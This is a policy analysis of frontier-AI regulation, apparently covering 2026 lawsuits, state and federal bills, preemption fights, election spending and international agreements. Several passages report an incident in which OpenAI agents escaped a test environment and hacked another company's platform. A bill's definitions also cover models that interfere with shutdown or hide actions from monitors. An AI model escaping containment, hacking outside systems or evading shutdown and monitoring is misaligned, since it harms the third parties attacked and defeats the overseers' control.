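| Federal contracts | Order to stop using Anthropic's products | Conditional release | Developers can give up federal business |
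| FTC consumer protection | Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Conditional release | Works case by case, mostly through settlements |

### The November lawsuit

States have laws against unfair business practices, and some let private groups sue under them. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want an order barring the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order would be a ban, the highest grade of limit, under a law that doesn't mention AI.

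California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
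- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint then quotes executives, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that same week that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.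 Securities law required Anthropic to disclose such risks, and the plaintiffs are now using the disclosure to ask for a ban. The gradual route needs weaker limits, such as this disclosure rule, to help bring about stronger ones, such as a ban, although this example will count for little if the suit fails.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles. One is that since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms AI models could cause. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023, when a medical association sued the insurer Aetna.

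Plaintiffs will find it harder to show that development itself is unlawful. Hacking is a crime, but no California statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so they have to rely on nuisance or on a judge's view of what is unfair. The companies can also argue that California regulated frontier developers in SB 53 without banning their work. Under a 1999 ruling, plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But SB 53 does not specifically permit developers to build dangerous models, and it preserves their other legal duties, so this defence looks weaker than the similar one that tobacco companies used against the FDA. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and a case seeking to halt frontier AI would probably qualify. An order against deploying agents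 that break into other people's computers would be much easier to justify.

There appears to have been no ruling by early December, and no defendant had filed a response when the suit became public.

State officials are trying similar arguments. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices, and in September he asked for a temporary injunction against new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The injunction would be a form of licensing, because OpenAI could continue with a third party's approval. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models about a week before the motion (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*), so the motion did not cause the pause. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states filed separate suits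 against OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

These suits fit Mahoney and Thelen's table better than Hacker's, because California's legislature did not change its loosely worded unfair competition law and plaintiffs are using it in a new way. But this is only an attempted conversion until a court accepts the new reading.

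### Safety institutes with new mandates

Governments can also convert a public body by changing its instructions. In late 2023, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new mandate was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

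The tests changed less than the mandate. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software skills. CAISI kept testing for cyber risks, but its first major public evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. CAISI still examines American models, but outsiders have learned less about the results since officials told it to pause its public reports.

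Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute continued a wider range of research under the new name, some of it quite far from the usual meaning of "security". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots and tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers.

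Conversion dropped individual rights from the American mandate and added competition with China. Neither body had its own statute, so both were easy to create and redirect. For anyone relying on such an institute to limit AI, what it tests and publishes is a better guide than its name or mission statement.

### Product safety law and general-purpose models

The EU wrote a new statute for AI but borrowed much of its design from product safety law. Under that system, legislators set broad safety requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer, or in some cases an independent body, checks the product before sale, and authorities can take dangerous products off the market. The system works well for lifts and toys because they have a known purpose and stay much the same after they are sold.

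A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against, and other companies adapt it after release. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider, with its own duties, if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards by further training can take a tiny fraction of that amount, so a company can make a model far more dangerous without becoming a new provider.

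Product safety law also focuses on the moment of sale, but a frontier model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved GPT-5.6 and a more capable OpenAI model that was not yet on the market, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication. The EU's AI Office later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting.

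The design still has the major advantage of precedent. Product safety authorities could already order recalls, so it was natural for the EU to give the Commission a similar power over AI models.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials sometimes ask for restraint without publicly citing any law. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the companies to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

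On 5 December the two companies replied with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The request went further than the June export order in one way, because it concerned research, while the order concerned only who could use a finished model. But the request seems to have had no legal force, and the companies adopted only part of what the agency wanted. The NSA has had a similar experience before. In 1978 it obtained a secrecy order over a Wisconsin professor's encryption device but dropped it after protests, and in the early 1980s it turned to a voluntary scheme in which academics sent it papers before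 publication.

That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a good argument against a long pause, but a short pause might still help if it gave banks and governments time to replace vulnerable systems before the details spread.

### What courts might allow

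A federal agency that tried to license AI under an old statute would probably run into the major questions doctrine, because few decisions have more economic significance than whether the leading AI companies may release their products. The US Supreme Court used the doctrine against the EPA's power plant rules. In February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, so even a statute about foreign threats has limits. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so how far it applies to national security powers is unsettled.

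Courts also now defer much less to agencies' readings of statutes. Until 2024, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently since the law was new, but a conversion is by definition a new reading. The Court is still working out how far the ruling goes. In an October 2026 case on criminal sentencing, Justice Gorsuch worried that continued deference to one federal body could leave a "pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, though Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* found other justices less concerned.

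These doctrines are less of an obstacle than they look. They concern federal agencies, so they do not bind a California judge interpreting California's unfair competition law. They also matter only if somebody sues and the case lasts long enough for a ruling. A company that needs the government's goodwill may accept a doubtful reading of the law that it could defeat in court. Anthropic obeyed the June order and negotiated, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after only a request.

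Companies can bring free speech claims against state laws too. A law that makes a company convey a specific message usually has to pass strict scrutiny, and few laws do, according to an explainer in Lawfare. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. The state could answer that a safety framework describes the company's own product and procedures, which makes it closer to an ordinary factual disclosure.

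It is less clear whether building or running a model is speech. In *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball doubted that the First Amendment would stop burdensome AI regulation, because nearly every justice in a social media case had seemed sceptical that using AI tools counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida also declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But after the events of June 2026, in a post quoted in TheZvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball called for test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. In the same post, he anticipated the worry that a broad victory could also invalidate mild AI laws.

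### Openly published weights

Free speech arguments are strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model after release, but nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. A limit on open weights therefore has to come before publication. American courts presume that such prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional, and the government generally has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger to justify one.

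In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on First Amendment grounds, but an appeals court withdrew one of the main rulings to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Model weights may get less protection than that software did, because programmers can read source code, while weights are a mass of numbers that serve only to direct a computer. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. That seems sensible, because a system with clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would have a better chance in court whether or not judges decide that weights are speech. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also sees a path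 to federal regulation of open weights, though a narrow one.

Export law mostly exempts published material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exemption, even though Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was already publicly available online. The Institute for Law & AI describes a possible way round the exemption. Separate rules forbid Americans to "support" foreign weapons programmes or certain military intelligence work, and giving access to a model might count as support in some circumstances.

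The exemption matters more as open models improve. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. If officials blocked a dangerous closed model but left open models alone, anyone might be able to download a comparable open model about half a year later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The advanced chips needed to train a model are the clearest example, since the government can stop a shipment of chips without restricting anyone's speech.

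Many companies oppose restrictions on open weights for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), which 77 companies and organisations had signed by late summer, they argue that open models let many researchers find and fix flaws, while a few closed models create single points of failure. Outside researchers do find flaws this way, but fixes do not reach copies people have already downloaded, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install them.

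Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that developers have options between fully "open" and fully "closed" release. A developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold others, or share the weights with selected researchers first. A rule requiring a period of restricted access before full publication would burden speech less than a ban, and it would give officials a chance to test the model while it could still be withdrawn.

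## Votes, lobbying and preemption: can industry block small steps?

California offers the closest test of whether smaller AI measures pass where larger ones fail. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year.

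| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
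| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure duties and whistleblower protections but dropped everything that would have given anyone other than the developer a say. It also lowered the fines. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

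OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue, so it focuses even more on large developers. Either Newsom changed his mind about this or it was not his main objection. SB 53's lighter burden on developers probably mattered more, along with a report from experts he appointed after the veto, which recommended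 more transparency and incident reporting.

The legislature passed both bills, so the larger one failed at a single veto point, the governor. This outcome fits the claim that small measures pass more easily, but in the same year a new president took office, Congress considered banning state AI laws, and voters heard much more about AI. Any of these changes might have made Newsom more willing to sign a bill, and nobody can separate their effects from the effect of the milder contents.

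### What New York dropped and Illinois added

New York offers a slightly cleaner comparison because the cuts happened within one bill. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing it in December. The final text has no such prohibition and its fines are a tenth as large, but it adds an office with power to write rules.

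In both states, the legislature was willing to restrict releases but the governor was not. A state law faces fewer veto points than a treaty, but that doesn't help advocates of limits much if industry can block a bill by persuading the governor alone.

In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which added audits but set no rule on releasing models either. A few days later, two members of Congress proposed to override it. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states, so these laws are weak evidence about what could pass elsewhere.

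### Attempts to override the states

Companies that fail to stop a state law can still ask Congress to override it, much as tobacco companies asked states to override city laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported the idea. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

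That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed shortly before the vote. But the industry could not get a majority for a measure that would have blocked state laws and offered nothing in exchange. Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They preferred to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

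Preemption needs a vote in Congress, so the veto points that make a treaty or a national AI law hard to pass also protect state laws. This partly explains why the administration turned to powers it already had. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for light regulation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. Commerce was also to withhold broadband grants from states with those laws. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules.

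Using a broadband programme to discourage AI regulation is also conversion, but it works against limits. Courts may not allow it. The Supreme Court has let Congress attach conditions to grants if they relate to the purpose of the money and do not amount to coercion. In 1987 it allowed Congress to withhold 5% of a state's highway funds over its drinking age, but in 2012 it rejected a threat to all of a state's Medicaid money. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the grant conditions would almost certainly lead to lawsuits, and advised companies to keep preparing to comply with state laws.

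The task force can argue that a state law unduly restricts trade between states or conflicts with existing federal rules. Companies can also sue, as Elon Musk's xAI did at the end of 2025 over a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about training data. No court appears to have struck down any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026, and so far the industry has had more success weakening state bills before they became law than removing them afterwards.

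### Three bills in Congress

By late 2026 Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI. Three from the House show the range.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Moran | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Introduced | 25 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | July 2026 |
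| Models covered | Commerce Department decides | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Incident deadline | 7 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Homeland Security, after an incident | Commerce, before or after an incident |
| Highest daily fine | $2 million per violation | $20 million for defying an order | $10 million per violation of an order |

The mildest bill is the AI Incident Reporting Act. The Commerce Department would have to pass on reports of the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* notes that the public would not see the reports. In July, the bill was with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and Moran was its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident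 Reporting Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to keep the technical means to cut off users and shut a system down. Homeland Security could order a company to use those means if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court.

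The bill's cost threshold would cover less as computing gets cheaper, a problem New York avoided by dropping a similar test. But Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions every year, so the bill has some protection against drift. The department would also have to consider the burden on small businesses, which could move those revisions in either direction.

The FRONTIER Act is much broader. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. All would publish a report on each new model. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a yearly audit and a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements. Those that had spent above $10 billion would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess their handling of catastrophic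 risk. The two higher tiers also have revenue tests.

Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Many critics of the June 2026 export order wanted a similar power, one that would let the government act fast but require it to give reasons and meet a deadline. An order could temporarily halt development itself, which is the highest grade of limit.

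In return, the bill would make its emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one to Anthropic might then be unlawful, unless Commerce gave a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

None of the three bills had become law by early December, and any not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. It was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the chamber. Democrats will hold a majority in both chambers from January, which should help Lieu reintroduce the bill, although Trump could veto it.

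### When preemption would freeze protection

A federal law that preempted state AI rules would freeze protection if it imposed few duties of its own and proved too hard to amend, as ERISA did in Hacker's account.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it somewhat arguable whether the bar covers laws already in force, but Trahan's office said the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The Act would preserve general laws and rules on how people use AI.

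On paper, the bill's duties go beyond anything the three states require, so preemption on these terms could leave the public better protected, at least at first. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, the non-profit that had criticised the secret federal framework, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately, while the market of independent assessors would take years to set up. If federal audits were not ready by 2028, when Illinois's first audits are due, developers might face neither.

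Drift could cause a longer-lasting gap. The bill lets officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them. Federal officials therefore could not extend the act by rule to capable models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and states might not be allowed to cover those models either. Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and developers could keep the gap open just by blocking that law.

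An expiry date on preemption would help a great deal, because the states would regain their powers unless the industry could get Congress to vote for preemption again. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have preempted state rules for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill dropped the time limit, and ARI complained that this would restrict the states permanently.

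Congress could also set a minimum that states may exceed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. No bill text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling.

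Developers can fairly complain that a federal floor would still leave them facing up to fifty different sets of rules. The three existing laws are so alike that the compliance burden is modest for now, but it would grow if states wrote conflicting technical standards. Congress could reduce the problem by standardising report formats and deadlines, which differ for no obvious safety reason, while leaving states free to add substantive limits.

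### Whether the year's incidents raised the grade of limit

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later. The bill's printed draft is date-stamped 13 July, though much of the news coverage presented it as a response to the breach. Moran's reporting bill is older still. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released it on the day of the disclosure, so they must have written nearly all of it before then. The breach drew attention to these bills, but it cannot explain their contents. Earlier events might, including Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos and the withdrawal of two models in June.

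The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that made it famous. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The test arguably stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was not yet on the market.

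Strict proposals were not new either. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

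After July, though, people with more power to enact such ideas took them up. By mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" warranted binding safety standards set by government (ARI, 2026). In November, Newsom's administration released recommendations for mandatory state safety standards, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. The recommendations and two federal proposals from the same week would all allow some kind of emergency action (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*).

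The incidents probably contributed to this, since the September letter cites them directly. But an election was also approaching, voters were angry about data centres, and former employees of AI companies were warning about the dangers. These pressures grew at the same time, so the dates cannot show how much the incidents mattered. Proposals are also easy to make. The highest grade of limit under discussion in Congress had hardly changed since 2024, and Congress had still not enacted any limit of that grade.

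### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the midterm elections. Super PACs are campaign groups that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,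 2026).

Some reports give a figure of $250 million for AI election money, but that includes the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts crypto's share at about $170 million. The two industries' most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race, involved crypto money, so it is weak evidence about AI. Registered lobbying involves less money than either industry's election spending. OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

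The largest AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress, but another will probably take the seat. It is also hard to credit the result to money, because the better-funded side lost.

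In November, the candidate Leading the Future had backed most heavily in a competitive race also lost. Two super PACs linked to the group had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

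The money may still have had influence despite these defeats. Candidates lose for many reasons, and it was a good year for Democrats. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. Much of Leading the Future's general election spending went to safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn some goodwill from the winner. White describes crypto groups doing the same and then advertising their high success rate.

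A super PAC may also work mainly as a threat. Sledge describes the model as raising a huge fund to punish candidates who favour regulation. If legislators back down before an election, spending records and vote counts don't show it. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over his bill, and the final version was weaker. The timing is suggestive, but Hochul was not the target, she also faced direct lobbying, and California had just given her a milder text to copy. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a legislator's account of changing a vote, or a clause that moved from a company's draft into a bill.

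The threat may be weaker now. Bores said the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best out of public view. The industry may still do well in negotiations over thresholds and definitions, even if it can no longer win highly publicised elections.

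### Small laws as a substitute for larger ones

The record also fits a less encouraging explanation, that companies accept small measures to head off larger ones. SB 53 passed with Anthropic's support after SB 1047 had failed, and it mostly required what the leading developers already did. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national AI rules that would displace the states' rules. Philip Morris made a similar bargain in backing the 2009 tobacco law, which stopped states from setting their own product standards.

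If small laws satisfied legislators, demand for stricter ones should have fallen after they passed, but so far it has not. Within a year of SB 53, Illinois had added audits, and California, the first state to act, was considering mandatory standards by November 2026. Yet this might have happened faster without SB 53, because legislators with no disclosure law to point to could have returned with something like SB 1047. We cannot test this, since we cannot observe what California would have done without the law.

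Companies also differ in what they want, so it is misleading to speak of one industry strategy. Amodei gave money to the network that backed Bores, while Brockman gave money to the one that opposed him. What a company asks for in return for supporting a rule is a better guide to its motives. A developer that supports a reporting duty and leaves states free to go further has not blocked stricter laws. If it supports the duty only on the condition that Congress forbids stricter state laws, it may be trying to avoid those laws, and it gives up little in exchange if it already does what the duty requires.

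The election has increased what supporters of a federal ceiling must concede to get one. They will face a less friendly Congress in January, so they have a reason to offer stronger federal duties before then, while Democrats have a reason to wait.

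## International agreements: do national measures add up?

A national law on frontier AI applies only to companies and sales within that country's borders, so a model blocked in one country may still be on sale in another. But national rules can spread when companies apply one country's rules everywhere, governments copy each other's definitions, testers agree on common methods, regulators accept each other's audits, or states add strict protocols to a loose convention. The first three have begun in AI, though they have done much more to spread disclosure than the power to stop a model.

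### How a national rule crosses borders

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the first route the "Brussels effect", after the EU's record of setting rules that companies then follow worldwide. Companies do this when a market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it would cost more than complying everywhere. Safety testing partly fits this pattern, because a developer can train a model once and use the same test results in the EU and California.

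Releases are much easier to divide by region. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. If the European Commission ordered a provider to withdraw a model, the provider could block European users and keep selling elsewhere. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU, has not yet appeared in AI. It also finds that many governments that might have copied the EU have given up on binding regulation or sought deals with the US or China.

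The clearest case of one country's restriction taking effect worldwide is the US export order of June 2026. It restricted access only for foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to both models because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company that built a nationality check could avoid this next time.

Governments have been more willing to copy definitions. California, New York and Illinois took the threshold of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's 2023 order, and South Korea uses it too. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the EU Code, a proposal by Anthropic, and the commitments that 20 companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. They differ on outside evaluation, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB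 1047's shutdown requirement. So governments agree most about the lowest grade of limit. Because they copy thresholds, a badly chosen one can also go out of date in several places at once.

The Seoul commitments went further on paper than the statutes, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set, but nobody enforces the commitments. The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed them and so agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, yet the Future of Life Institute listed none for it that November.

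Shared testing methods would let a government without frontier developers rely on another's results. National AI institutes have run joint tests since 2024, partly to learn how much small differences in set-up change a model's score. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that when countries align on testing, "safety travels with the technology". But a few companies hold the models, and their home governments can cut off foreign testers' access.

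Aviation shows how countries could accept each other's AI audits. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, counts aviation regulation among the most robustly enforced and best harmonised regimes. When one country's authority certifies an airliner, others generally accept most of its work. But this trust has limits, and after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Chinese and European regulators grounded the plane before the American authority that had certified it did.

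Frontier AI has no arrangement of this kind, and so far there is little to recognise. The Illinois audits, which have yet to begin, will cover a company's compliance, while the EU Code's outside evaluations cover the model, so neither could replace the other. The closest equivalent is a clause in California's SB 53 that lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is about as strict or stricter.

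Adding protocols to a convention worked for ozone, where governments added binding limits within about two years to a convention that had none. It can also be slow. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001 and its second protocol only in 2022. It now has a convention on AI and could add protocols to it in the same way.

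### What the existing instruments require

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they undertake | Enforcement | Grade of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 21 signatories, including the US, UK, Japan and EU | Manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies | Reports to a conference of the parties, once in force | Mostly disclosure, with a duty to consider bans |
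| G7 reporting framework (2025) | Companies that volunteer, about 20 in the first round | Answer a public questionnaire on how they manage risk | None | Disclosure |
| Network of national AI institutes (2024) | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | None | Outside checking, if developers give access |
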